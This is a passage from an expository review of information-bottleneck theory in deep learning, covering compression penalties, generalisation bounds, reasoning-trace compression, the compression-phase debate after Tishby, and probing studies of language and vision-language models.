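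Alemi and colleagues also tested resistance to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. They altered 30 correctly classified photographs to try to make each network label them "soccer ball". This worked every time on the noiseless network and 17 times on the compressed one, where the alterations also had to be nearly seven times as large. All 30 attacks on the compressed network still produced some wrong label. On MNIST, much of the robustness remained when the compression penalty was almost zero, which they attributed to the shape of the classifier. So compression accounts for only some of the improvement, and these tests cover only attacks known in 2016.

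### Other bottlenecks, and what a decoder can use

The deterministic information bottleneck replaces I(X;T) with the entropy H(T). Because H(T) = I(X;T) + H(T|X), randomness in the encoder now increases the quantity being minimized, so the best encoder is a hard assignment. In the four-input example at β = 3, the soft code and the hard two-group code both have an entropy of 1 bit, but the hard code is better because it has more relevance.

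The nonlinear information bottleneck keeps the decoder but drops the fixed reference distribution. The encoder's output has Gaussian noise, so p(t) is approximately a mixture of Gaussians, one for each training image, and the distances between them give an upper bound on I(X;T). The codes can then form separate clusters without a penalty for their distance from a single central Gaussian.

The decodable bottleneck counts only the information that a given family of classifiers can use. Suppose T consists of two independent fair bits, and Y is 1 when they differ. T determines Y, so I(T;Y) is 1 bit. But a linear classifier can only weight the two bits and add them up, so it can do no better than give each label a probability of one half. T therefore contains no information about Y that a linear classifier can use.

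Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, build on a measure that makes this distinction. For a family V of permitted decoders, the usable information is

I_V(T→Y) = H(Y) − min E[−log f(y|t)], over all decoders f in V.

Usable information equals I(T;Y) when V contains every possible decoder. For any smaller family it can be lower, and processing can raise it. For example, a layer that computes whether the two bits differ raises the information available to a linear classifier from 0 to 1 bit. The data processing inequality still holds, because I(T;Y) was already 1 bit. Usable information can therefore measure how later layers make information easier to decode, which mutual information does not capture. A probe's result is more exactly described as an estimate of the information that its own family of decoders can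 use.

The variational method's lower bound on relevance equals this quantity when the decoder is the best in its family. Dubois and colleagues therefore regard the bound as the right objective when the eventual classifier comes from a known family, rather than as a poor estimate of I(T;Y).

Dubois and colleagues also replace the complexity term. During training, extra decoders from V are trained to predict arbitrary labels for examples within one class, such as a random "0" or "1" for each cat, while the encoder is trained to make them fail. If no decoder in V can tell two cats apart, none can memorise which cats were in the training set. They prove that, when the variables are finite and the input determines the label, every decoder in V that fits the training data best will then also have the lowest achievable loss on new data. The proof applies to representations that are optimal under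 the true distribution, which training can only approximate. In tests on 562 networks, this kind of minimality correlated strongly with performance on new data.

### Why compressing should help on new data

A network can fit its training examples by storing accidental details of each one. Limiting how much the representation T stores might prevent this, but proving it requires relating the number of bits in T to the network's error on unseen examples.

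The original method is an awkward starting point for such a proof because it assumes that p(x,y) is already known, which leaves little to learn. In practice, users estimate p(x,y) from the frequencies in a sample. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and Generalization with the Information Bottleneck*, bounded how far the information computed from a sample can be from the true value. Their bound applies to variables with finitely many values and is tighter when T has fewer values.

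A thousand examples leave most of the 4,096 possible inputs unseen, which makes it impossible to estimate each input's label probability separately. If T sorts the inputs into two equal groups, each group has about 500 examples, enough to estimate a label probability of 0.85 with a standard error of 0.016.

This result is about estimating information and does not bound the classification errors of a trained network. It also favors representations that take few values, but a representation can have a low I(X;T) and still take very many values.

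A later conjecture addressed the classification errors directly. The generalisation gap is the average loss on new data minus the average loss on the training data. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, attribute to Shwartz-Ziv and others the conjecture that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ √[ (2^I(X;T) + log(2/δ)) / 2n ],

where n is the number of training examples. If this were true, each bit removed from T would nearly halve the number of examples needed for the same guarantee, as long as the exponential term dominates.

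The conjecture fails when the encoder learns from the same examples. Suppose there are 10,000 training images with two equally common labels, and the encoder outputs the stored correct label for each training image and 0 for every other image. T is a single binary digit, so I(X;T) is at most 1 bit, and the formula gives a gap of less than 2 percentage points with 95% confidence. The actual gap is about 50 points, because the network makes no errors on the training images and mislabels about half of the others.

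Kawaguchi and colleagues repair the bound by adding a term for what the encoder has absorbed from the training set S. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, their main theorem is

gap ≤ √[ (I(X;T|Y) + I(encoder;S) + 1) / n ].

The first term, I(X;T|Y) = I(X;T) − I(T;Y), counts the bits about the input that don't help predict the label. The second measures how much someone could learn about the training set by inspecting the encoder. In the look-up example, inspecting the encoder reveals which images with label 1 were in the training set. If the training set has 5,000 of the half a million possible images with that label, that is about 40,000 bits, so the bound no longer rules out a large gap. The second term disappears if the encoder was fixed before the training examples were drawn, as can happen when a team reuses a network trained on other data.

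The theorem assumes independent examples from the same distribution, a bounded loss, and finite sets of inputs and encoders. Kawaguchi and colleagues argue that digital computers satisfy the finiteness condition, and extend the result to continuous inputs by adding a term to account for rounding T.

They then trained 540 networks on CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, with different architectures and training settings. The minimum of I(X;T) over layers had a correlation of 0.72 with the gap in loss, and the combined quantity from the theorem had a correlation of 0.85. When they compared rankings instead, the average of I(X;T) over layers scored 0.848 and the combined quantity scored 0.863. So how much the second term adds depends on the summary used. All of these figures also depend on noise added for the measurement, because the networks were deterministic.

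The theorem guarantees a small gap when both terms are low, but networks with high values may also do well. Kawaguchi and colleagues say that compression is not necessary to control the gap, and Dubois and colleagues point to invertible networks, which discard no information and still perform strongly. The variational loss penalises only a bound on I(X;T), so it may leave the second term large. The correlations come from networks that were trained without a penalty on I(X;T) and differed in many ways at once, so they do not show that reducing I(X;T) alone would have reduced the gap. Whether such networks compress during ordinary training is a separate dispute.

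### A penalty on concept layers

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts that people have named, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and then predicts the species from those concepts. A user who notices a wrong concept can overwrite it and get a new classification. Often, though, the predicted concept values also carry other details of the image, which researchers call leakage. The classifier may come to depend on those details, which are lost when the user overwrites the concept.

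*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty on I(X;T), where T is the concept layer. The rest of the objective rewards information between the concepts and the label, and between the concepts and the features from which the network computes them. One version uses variational bounds and another uses a direct estimate of I(X;T), with a weight of 0.5 on the compression term. The table gives some of the paper's accuracies on pictures of birds (CUB), animals (AwA2) and everyday objects (aPY). Soft concepts are probabilities, and hard concepts are yes-or-no values. Joint training fits both steps together, and independent training fits them separately.

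| Data and model | No penalty | Bound version | Estimator version | Network without concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, soft, joint | 70.8% | 72.7% | 72.6% | 91.9% |
| CUB, hard, independent | 64.4% | 68.9% | 69.1% | 91.9% |
| AwA2, soft, joint | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.4% | 89.3% |
| AwA2, hard, independent | 83.6% | 82.3% | 83.4% | 89.3% |
| aPY, soft, joint | 79.7% | 85.0% | 86.0% | 86.6% |

Accuracy rose in all 14 of Galliamov and colleagues' comparisons on the bird dataset but fell in seven of 14 on the animal dataset, which does not fit their statement that the penalised models consistently do better. On the bird dataset, one leakage score dropped from 4.69 to about 2.0 for the soft joint model, while the change for the hard independent model was within the spread between runs.

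They also replaced groups of predicted concepts with the true ones. Averaged over the number of groups replaced, the soft joint model's accuracy on birds was 54.4% without the penalty and 65.6% with the bound version of the penalty. Both averages are below the accuracies the table gives for the same types of model without replacement, which is hard to reconcile with their report that each correction improved the penalised models.

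It is also uncertain whether compression caused the gains. Galliamov and colleagues estimated the information in the layers and found that some models trained without the penalty stored less about the input than the penalised ones. They suggest that the unpenalised models had discarded useful features along with useless ones. Their tests of six weights on the compression term were inconclusive. The new training objective may well help, but these measurements do not show that a lower I(X;T) is the reason.

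### Compressing reasoning traces

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer a question. These reasoning traces improve accuracy, but each token (a word or piece of a word) takes time and computing power. *Reasoning as Compression* (Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi, 2026) treats the prompt as X, the trace as T and the correct answer as Y.

They argue that the ordinary bottleneck does not suit this case, because the model reads both the prompt and the trace when it writes the answer. The objective could then reward a trace for information that the prompt already supplies. They describe this as a violation of the chain Y–X–T, but a trace generated from the prompt alone satisfies that chain. The model instead violates the chain X–T–Y, which would hold if the decoder read only T.

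Their conditional objective is to maximise I(T;Y|X) − βI(X;T), where β weights the compression term. If Y is the correct answer and the trace T is generated from the prompt X alone, I(T;Y|X) is zero, because the trace adds no Shannon information about the answer. In practice, the reward is 1 when the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. This is closer to usable information, because a model of limited capacity finds the answer to a mathematics problem more easily with the steps written out, even though the problem may already determine the answer.

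Massoli and colleagues penalize each trace using a second language model that does not see the prompt. The penalty for each token is −log of the probability that this model gives it after the preceding tokens. At their milder setting, β = 0.00005, a trace with a total penalty of 2,000 nats loses a tenth of the reward for a correct answer. If the second model gave every token the same probability, every token would have the same penalty, and the method would reduce to an ordinary penalty on length.

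They trained small models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The results for one of them, DeepScaleR-1.5B, are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Training | Accuracy | Tokens per trace |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44.8% | 6,747 |
| Published model with a length penalty | 39.7% | 2,334 |
| Conditional bottleneck, mild | 46.3% | 5,101 |
| Conditional bottleneck, stronger | 45.7% | 4,814 |
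| Conditional bottleneck, larger second model | 44.7% | 3,370 |

In the last row, the length falls by half and accuracy drops only slightly. The gain in the third row is less certain. On one of the five tests, a competition with 30 problems, accuracy rose from 38.2% to 40.2%, with standard errors of 1.5 and 1.9 points. Across all models and tests, the mild setting raised accuracy in 25 of 32 comparisons.

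To test whether varying the penalty by token helps beyond shortening the traces, Massoli and colleagues also trained models with an equal penalty for every token and compared traces of nearly the same length. The bottleneck models were 3.9 points more accurate for DeepScaleR and 1.6 points more accurate for another small model. This comparison lists 49.9% for a setting that scores 46.3% in the main results, so only the differences within it are safe to use. The bottleneck models also used less filler, even though predictable tokens carry the smallest penalties. Markers of redundancy were 38.5% rarer per token in one model and 50% rarer in the other than in the most accurate model trained with equal penalties. Filler still adds to the total penalty, and the model can drop it without losing the answer.

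### Shortcuts and discarded information

A bottleneck trained for one target removes information that another target may need. In the MNIST experiments of Kolchinsky and colleagues, moderate pressure to compress left 3.3 bits per image, enough to identify the digit. The information needed for a second task, such as judging the slant of the handwriting, would be gone, and by the data processing inequality no later layer could restore it.

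The framework in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) suggests a reply. It separates the task, which determines what a representation has to preserve, from the constraints on the representation's form, and it classes the bottleneck as a constraint. The remedy would then be a broader task, such as predicting several labels or a hidden part of the image. Someone still has to decide what the representation may discard, because if the target is the whole input, then Y = X and L = (1 − β) I(X;T), and for any β above 1 the best representation keeps everything. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (Shwartz-Ziv and LeCun, 2023) says that the role of the bottleneck is still unclear for networks that learn without labels, where nobody has specified the later tasks.

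For a system with one fixed purpose, losing information that the purpose doesn't require may be harmless or even intended. The reasoning models provide a partial test of this loss because they were trained only on mathematics. With the mild penalty, DeepScaleR gained 2.2 points on a broad test of knowledge, but another 1.5-billion-parameter model lost 1.5 points on graduate-level science questions. Because this penalty acts on the written trace, these results do not show what a strong penalty on internal layers would remove.

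A predictive shortcut creates a different problem, because the penalty may make the network keep the wrong feature. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. The background, grass or sand, matches the animal in 95% of the photographs. The network's reading of the body shape matches in 90%, and its errors are independent of the background's mismatches. The background then provides 0.714 bits of information about the label, the shape 0.531 bits, and the two together 0.829 bits. Storing either feature takes 1 bit, and storing both takes 1.584 bits. Of these codes, the one that stores only the background has the lowest L for every β between about 1.4 and 5.

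A network trained without the penalty would make the same wrong predictions, so one could blame the photographs instead. When the two features disagree, the background predicts the animal better in these data, so the best classifier always follows it. In a place where the background is unrelated to the animal, both networks would be right half the time.

The representations still differ. The uncompressed one contains the shape, so a new last layer trained on photographs from the new place could be right 90% of the time. The compressed one has lost the shape, so its encoder would need retraining. A higher β would avoid this by keeping both features, but nothing in the original photographs justifies the extra 0.584 bits for the shape. Justifying them requires photographs in which the link between animal and background is broken, or an objective that uses interventional distributions.

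## Whether ordinary training compresses what a network stores

The networks in the previous section had a penalty on I(X;T) in their training objective. Engineers train most networks without one, simply to reduce errors on the training examples. In *Deep learning and the information bottleneck principle* (2015), Naftali Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky suggested that such training might approach the bottleneck's solution anyway, and proposed checking this by plotting each layer in the information plane. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby did so two years later. Their account combines four claims, which need separate evidence:

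- Training has two phases. Layers first gain information about the label (fitting) and then lose information about the input (compression).
- The randomness of the training procedure causes the compression.
- Compression is largely responsible for a network's good performance on new data.
- Trained layers end up on or very near the information curve.

### The 2017 experiment

The task used the 4,096 binary patterns described earlier. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby gave each pattern a score that stays the same when the pattern is rotated, and compared the score with a threshold that about half the patterns exceed. A smooth function turned the comparison into a probability, so the labels of patterns with scores near the threshold were slightly random. A pattern provides about 0.99 bits of information about its label.

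The network had fully connected layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units, although the plotted average paths come from a version with slightly different widths. Every unit outside the final layer applied tanh, an S-shaped function that is nearly straight around zero and levels off at −1 and 1. A unit is saturated when its output is close to either limit. Training used stochastic gradient descent, which at each step uses a small random batch of examples to estimate how the error would change with each weight (the gradient), then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. An epoch is one pass through the training examples.

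They trained 50 networks, each with its own random starting weights and random selection of training patterns. They calculated I(X;T) and I(T;Y) for each layer from all 4,096 patterns, using the 30 equal bins per unit described earlier. Because this includes every pattern, I(T;Y) reflects performance on new patterns as well as on the training ones.

When the networks trained on 85% of the patterns, their deeper layers started with little information about the label and gained more during the first few hundred epochs. Over the following thousands of epochs, the layers' information about the input fell, while their information about the label mostly kept rising. The 50 networks followed similar paths despite large differences in their final weights, which led Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby to suggest that interpreting single neurons can be meaningless.

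The network began to compress near epoch 350, and its gradients changed at the same point. The average gradient had been much larger than the variation between batches, but it then became much smaller. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby call the period before this change drift and the period after it diffusion.

Two further experiments varied the amount of data and the number of layers. When the networks trained on only 5% of the patterns, the compression phase also removed information about the label. The paper attributes this overfitting largely to compression. This limits the claim that compression helps on new data. With 80% of the patterns, a network with one hidden layer still had little information about the label after 10,000 epochs, but one with six hidden layers had all the relevant information at its output within 400.

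They argue that depth helps because diffusion time grows exponentially with the amount of compression. If compressing by an amount a takes eᵃ steps, a single layer needs about 403 steps to compress by 6, while three layers that each compress by 2 need about 22 in total.

Training on a different artificial task without the rotational symmetry produced the same two phases. On MNIST, the researchers measured only the gradients and took the change from drift to diffusion as sufficient evidence that compression would occur there too.

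### Information in a network without noise

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues tested most of these claims in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (2019). Their critique, which first appeared in 2018, begins with a measurement problem.

Suppose a single unit has output h = wX, where X is Gaussian with variance 1 and w is not zero. Without noise, h determines X to every decimal place, and X has infinitely many, so I(X;h) is infinite whatever the weight. The same is true of a tanh unit, because it is also invertible. The information therefore stays infinite throughout training and can't show a compression phase.

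One can get a finite value by pretending that the unit has noise. If T = h + noise, and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, then

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²/σ²).

With w = 1, this gives 0.5 bits for σ = 1, 3.3 bits for σ = 0.1 and 6.6 bits for σ = 0.01. The unit is the same in all three cases, and nothing in a noiseless network favours one value of σ over another. Binning has a similar effect because it treats nearby outputs as identical.

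The 2017 task has a finite set of inputs, and the exact information is 12 bits as long as every input pattern produces different activity. Saxe and colleagues checked this by measuring at the computer's numerical precision, roughly 2³² bins per unit instead of 30. Most layers then stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Only the smallest layers near the output lost information, and this happened near the end of training, when their units were so saturated that the computer rounded different outputs to the same number.

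Adding noise or bins only for the analysis causes two problems. The noise assumed at one layer does not pass into the next, so a later layer can appear to contain more information than an earlier one, which would violate the data processing inequality. Rescaling a layer also changes the measured value, so networks with identical outputs can receive different values. Better estimation would not solve these problems. Saxe and colleagues could calculate the information exactly in some of their networks, but they still had to choose a noise level first.

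### How saturation produces a compression phase

A network of three neurons can show how the bins could create the 2017 result. The input X is again Gaussian with variance 1, a single hidden unit computes tanh(wX), and the analyst sorts its output into 30 equal bins. Because the input fully determines the bin, the measured information equals the entropy of the binned output.

| Weight w | Inputs in the two outermost bins | Measured information (bits) |
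|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 2.6 |
| 1 | 9% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 87% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.2 |

At w = 0.1, the outputs are close to zero and fall into only a few bins. A larger weight spreads them out and raises the measured information. As the weight grows further, most outputs are near −1 or 1, so the bins capture little more than the sign of the input, which is 1 bit. The exact information is infinite in every row.

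Training takes a tanh network along the same path. Its weights usually start small, which keeps the units on the straight part of the curve, where the network can compute only linear functions of its input. The weights must grow for the network to learn anything else. Saxe and colleagues confirmed that the weights grew in the networks they trained, and that the units in the last layers saturated.

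The rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common alternative to tanh, outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it levels off on one side only. In the three-neuron model, half of the inputs land in the bin for zero. The rest spread over more bins as the weight increases, and each doubling of a large weight adds about half a bit to the measured information.

Saxe and colleagues then modified the 2017 code to use ReLU units and 100 equal bins covering the whole range of activity during training. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, and the network still did well on new patterns. In larger networks trained on MNIST, measured with assumed Gaussian noise instead of bins, the tanh network again compressed and the ReLU network did not, except in its final layer, whose units saturate at both ends. Each of these MNIST results comes from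 a single training run. Softsign, which levels off more gently than tanh, produced less compression, and a smoothed version of ReLU produced none.

They could also remove the compression without changing the network, by spacing the bins equally over a tanh unit's input instead of its output. This makes the output bins much finer near −1 and 1. With these bins, most layers in the 2017 setup no longer showed compression.

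These results refute the claim that training generally has a compression phase, because whether the phase appears depends on the choice of unit or bins. They do not prove that ReLU networks keep all the information in their inputs. With fixed bins, a ReLU layer's measured information rises as its activity grows, and that rise could mask a loss of detail elsewhere.

### Gradient noise

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute compression to the part of training after the error becomes small. The average gradient is then close to zero, and random differences between batches move the weights around. Over time, this random movement spreads the weights as widely as possible while the training error stays low. They conclude that it also maximizes the uncertainty about the input given a layer's activity, which minimizes I(X;T).

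Saxe and colleagues object to the last step. A wide spread of weights means that different training runs end with different networks, but the information I(X;T) concerns one finished network and the inputs it receives. Each of those networks could preserve its input perfectly. For instance, a square matrix of random weights is almost always invertible.

They also tested the explanation directly by training networks in two ways. One estimated the gradient from a single randomly chosen example at each step, and the other used all the training examples, which removes the randomness. The tanh networks compressed strongly under both methods, and the ReLU networks also followed much the same paths under both. Random batches were therefore not necessary for compression in these cases.

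The change from drift to diffusion is not sufficient for compression either, since it occurred in all of their networks, including ReLU and linear ones that did not compress. This undermines Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's inference from gradients to compression on MNIST. It also removes the support for their explanation of why extra layers speed up training, though the speed-up could have another cause.

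### Compression and performance on new data

To study performance on new data, Saxe and colleagues used linear networks, whose units output weighted sums of their inputs. One network, the teacher, generates labels from random inputs and adds noise to them. A second network, the student, has a hidden layer and learns from these examples. The student's expected error on new data has an exact formula, as does its information once one fixes a noise level.

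The student networks did not compress. One performed well on new data and another overfitted badly, but their information about the input changed in much the same way during training. The reason for the difference in overfitting is unclear, because the paper lists 100 inputs and 100 training examples for both. Tanh networks trained on 30% of the patterns from the 2017 task compressed substantially and still overfitted modestly.

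| | Good performance on new data | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | Tanh network in the 2017 setup | Tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| No compression | ReLU network, one linear network | Another linear network |

Compression, as these methods measure it, is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. This is consistent with the generalisation bounds in the previous section, under which a network with high I(X;T) can still perform well.

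A network can learn to ignore irrelevant inputs without a separate compression phase. Saxe and colleagues trained a student network on a teacher that used only 30 of its 100 inputs, so the other 70 were pure noise. The student's information about the 30 relevant inputs rose during training, while its information about the 70 irrelevant ones rose at first and then fell. The fall happened while the student was still fitting the relevant inputs. Its total information about the input, I(X;T), still rose during training, so that measure did not reveal the fall.

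### Whether layers reach the information curve

The claim that trained layers reach the information curve has had less direct testing. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby took the predictions p(y|t) of each trained layer and used the first bottleneck equation to calculate the best encoder for those predictions at many values of β. For each layer, they kept the β whose encoder was closest to the layer's own. All five layers were close to the curve, and its slope at each layer matched 1/β. Deeper layers had lower β.

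The curve depends only on the joint distribution of patterns and labels, but a layer's position also depends on the bins. At the computer's full precision, most layers would sit at 12 bits of complexity, although 6 bits are enough to preserve all the information about the label. So the match with the curve may be real for the 30-bin version of the network, but it doesn't show that the network itself reached an optimum.

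### Adaptive bins and networks with real noise

Some replies to the critique kept binning but improved the bins. In *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell adjusted their measurements to the range of activity in each layer as training went on, so that growing weights had less influence on the result. With these measurements, they found compression in networks with non-saturating units too, though the amount varied widely between random starts. A penalty on large weights increased compression. Only compression in the last layer correlated with better performance on new data.

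This is evidence that saturation is not the only cause, but the basic objection remains. Adaptive binning is still the analyst's choice, and the network does not use the bins.

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) avoided the objection in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* by making noise in the layers' activity part of the network's own operation. I(X;T) was therefore finite and described the network itself. They developed an estimator with guaranteed accuracy for this case and found that compression can occur, and that it happened when the network moved inputs of the same class closer together.

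An example with two equally likely inputs and noise of standard deviation 0.1 shows how clustering affects information. If the inputs produce activities of −1 and 1, the noise almost never confuses them, and the activity provides 1 bit about which input occurred. If training moves the activities to 0.98 and 1.02, the noise hides most of the difference and only about 0.03 bits remain.

Goldfeld and colleagues found the same clustering in networks without noise. In these networks I(X;T) is uninformative, but a binned estimate of it falls when many inputs gather in the same bins. They concluded that earlier studies had been measuring clustering. The 2017 observations were therefore more than a mistake, because gathering examples of one class together matters for classification. Goldfeld and colleagues also reported new evidence that compression may not cause good performance on unseen data.

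In *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks*, Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues (2018) trained networks on artificial data and constrained the weights during training so they could calculate the information using methods from statistical physics. They found no clear relation between compression and performance on new data. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) summarise this work in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* as showing that compression can happen even with ReLU units if the task has both relevant and irrelevant information.

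They also summarize a later study, from 2023, in which Wickstrøm and colleagues measured a fitting phase and a compression phase in VGG16, a much larger image network. The study's kernel-based estimator produced values that violated the data processing inequality at one layer. In a 2022 review of such studies, Geiger found that the choice of estimator profoundly affects the outcome.

The original theory therefore no longer holds in its general form. Results from full-batch training are strong evidence against gradient noise as the cause of compression, and several independent studies have shown that compression and good performance need not occur together. The best-supported remaining claim is that networks cluster examples from the same class. Whether this clustering counts as a loss of information depends on whether the network is itself noisy and, if not, on the resolution the analyst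 assumes.

### Compression in language models

Most of this evidence comes from small networks and image classifiers. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for the two phases in large language models. They mainly used OLMo2, an openly released family whose developers also published copies saved during training. They analysed the versions with 1, 7 and 32 billion parameters.

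Ordinary bins are impractical for layers with thousands of units. Conklin and colleagues used a softer version:

1. Scale each token's activity to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Pick 100 random directions and calculate how closely the activity aligns with each.
3. Turn the 100 values into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the closest directions dominate.
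4. Average these probabilities over all tokens in the sample and calculate the entropy of the average.
5. Do the same for the tokens with each particular label, and subtract the weighted average of these entropies from the overall entropy.

The label for the input X is the current token, alone or with up to three tokens before it. The label for the target Y is the same number of following tokens. The paper averages the results over layers and rescales them so that the highest possible entropy is 1. Its main sample is 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages.

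In the 7-billion-parameter model, information about the next token increased first, and information about the current token began to fall around the time the prediction error levelled off. The 32-billion model behaved similarly. The 1-billion model went through the first phase but then fluctuated without compressing much.

Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress complex data, but results for another family, Pythia, complicate this. The 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model followed the two-phase path, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still in the expansion phase late in training. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to the amount of training data, because the Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens and even the smallest OLMo2 model was trained on 4 trillion. Model size relative to training data may therefore matter more than size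 alone.

With labels of three or four tokens, relevance also fell in the second phase. This only partly matches the 2017 account, in which the layers discard irrelevant detail while keeping what predicts the target. Conklin and colleagues suspect the two fall together because the text before a token and the text after it come from nearly the same distribution.

They also calculated the ratio I(T;Y)/I(X;T), which they call optimality, for finished models from several developers. For 47 of these models, they compared optimality with average scores on six benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions, reasoning and instruction following. The figures in the table are rank correlations, with single tokens as the labels for complexity and relevance.

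| Quantity | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Relevance | 0.08 |
| Relevance divided by complexity | 0.52 |
| Information about which of two answers people preferred | 0.76 |

The correlation for relevance alone is indistinguishable from zero. The ratio did not predict instruction following alone (0.07), while information about preferences predicted it somewhat (0.39). Models from one developer often share data and methods, so the 47 models are not independent, and newer models may have both higher ratios and higher scores for other reasons. Nobody has shown that raising the ratio would improve a given model.

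The ratio is also an imperfect measure of "optimality". Conklin and colleagues compare the models with the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T) and acknowledge that the true information curve may be lower. In the earlier four-input example, the best codes at β = 2.5 and β = 10 have ratios of 0.46 and 0.39. Both are on the curve, so neither is more optimal than the other. A model could raise its ratio by moving to a point of lower complexity on the same curve.

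A language model computes its activity from the whole preceding context, up to 512 tokens here. If X is only the last few tokens, T also depends on earlier tokens, so the data processing inequality no longer guarantees that relevance stays below complexity. In some of the estimates with four-token labels, relevance does exceed complexity, which the paper attributes to sparse data.

The method avoids part of the measurement objection because it uses only the direction of the activity. Uniformly larger activity therefore has no effect, which removes the cause of the rise and fall in the three-neuron model. But the result still depends on the 100 directions and the temperature. Exact information would be finite here, because the token labels are discrete, but it would not fall as long as the exact activity still identified the token. The measured decline is better understood as activity for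 different tokens becoming harder to tell apart at a fixed resolution, which resembles the clustering that Goldfeld and colleagues described. Conklin and colleagues claim only to have estimated a quantity that allows comparisons on the same data, not the true entropy.

### What probes can recover from trained networks

Measuring how well a probe recovers a particular detail from a network's activity avoids the need to assume noise. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) did this in *What do your logits know?* with three vision-language models, which take images and text as input. They showed each model a picture and asked for a one-word answer to whether it contained a certain object. The answer needs only one bit, so an ideal bottleneck for this question would discard nearly everything else in the picture.

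One set of pictures showed three to ten simple objects that differed in shape, colour, size and material. The probes received either the activity of a hidden layer or the final logits, which are the scores the model gives possible next tokens before turning them into probabilities. The table gives results for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The background count is the number of objects other than the one in the question.

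| What the probe received | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Average error in the background count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 12% | 50% | 2.00 |
| Best hidden layer | 85% | 89% | 0.60 |
| Two highest logits ("yes" and "no") | 14% | 56% | 1.78 |
| About 30 to 40 highest logits | 84% | 73% | 1.51 |
| Fifteen times as many logits | 85% | 87% | 0.84 |

When a question mentioned the colour or size, the probe might have recovered it from the question instead of the picture. No question mentioned the number of background objects. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore analysed mentioned and unmentioned attributes separately. Probes recovered mentioned attributes more accurately, but still recovered unmentioned ones well above chance.

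A probe's accuracy on new pictures is finite and requires no assumed noise or bins, so this study avoids the measurement objection. If a probe succeeds, the information is there, and a stronger probe might find more. However, the study did not measure I(X;T) as a whole and examined only finished models, so it cannot show whether these models stored more about their inputs earlier in training.

Even the model's output scores keep many details that the question at hand does not need. This counts against the simple view that each layer removes whatever is irrelevant to the answer. The bottleneck theory could still account for these details, because developers train such models to answer many kinds of questions, and an object's colour is relevant to some of them. Fedzechkina and colleagues point out that it is unclear what the target Y should be for a general-purpose model.

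Spiridonov and colleagues measured how much of a layer's input they could reconstruct from its output. They studied convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position of an image, so each output depends only on a small patch of the layer's input. For every layer, they fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct these patches. They scored each decoder by the share of the variation in new patches that it recovered, where 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

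Among layers with filters larger than one pixel, the first scored close to 1 in seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, while the last scored 0.1 to 0.4. Much of this drop comes from the architecture, because a layer with few outputs cannot preserve a patch that varies in many ways. To isolate the effect of training, Spiridonov and colleagues replaced the filters of one layer at a time with random ones and gave them the same patches.

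Training lowered the average score in 10 of 13 networks. The 13 included four trained on smaller images. The average change ranged from −0.103 to +0.039. In three of the 10 networks, the drop was smaller than 0.01, which the researchers consider too small to distinguish from the effect of the decoder. Training also changes the filters in ways that have opposite effects on the score. Copying only the directions that the trained filters respond to (their singular vectors) raised the score in 11 of 13 networks. Copying only the relative strengths of those directions lowered it in all 13, as did copying only how often each unit is active.

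This study also does not assume noise for its main score, but the score depends on the decoder, and Spiridonov and colleagues do not present it as Shannon information. The study compares trained filters with random ones rather than following a network through training. The random filters received patches from trained earlier layers, so the comparison leaves out the effect of training on those layers.

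They also checked how the score relates to mutual information, using Gaussian data with the same variances and correlations as real patches and adding noise to keep the exact mutual information finite. In three of the four layers they examined, the trained filters preserved less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. Yet in two of those three layers, a linear decoder reconstructed the patches better from the trained filters when the noise was low. Reconstruction quality depends mostly on the directions in which patches vary the most, while mutual information also counts directions in which they vary little.

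## The bottleneck as an account of neural coding

Researchers measuring information in artificial networks had to assume noise or group values into bins, because a noiseless layer can preserve every detail of its input. The problem is smaller with real nerve cells. Most of them signal with spikes, brief electrical pulses of nearly constant size, and the same stimulus rarely produces the same spikes twice. If an experimenter divides time into short windows and writes 1 for a spike and 0 for silence, five cells can produce only 32 patterns per window. The information between stimulus and pattern is then finite, and the noise that limits it comes from the cells themselves, although the experimenter still has to choose the width of the windows.

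In *Universality and individuality in a neural code*, Schneidman, Brenner and colleagues describe the problem of neural coding as understanding how sequences of spikes relate to stimuli, movements and, ultimately, thoughts. For a sensory neuron, this means finding which features of the stimulus its spikes carry, and why those and not others. Researchers have used the bottleneck to study both questions.

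### Which information is worth sending

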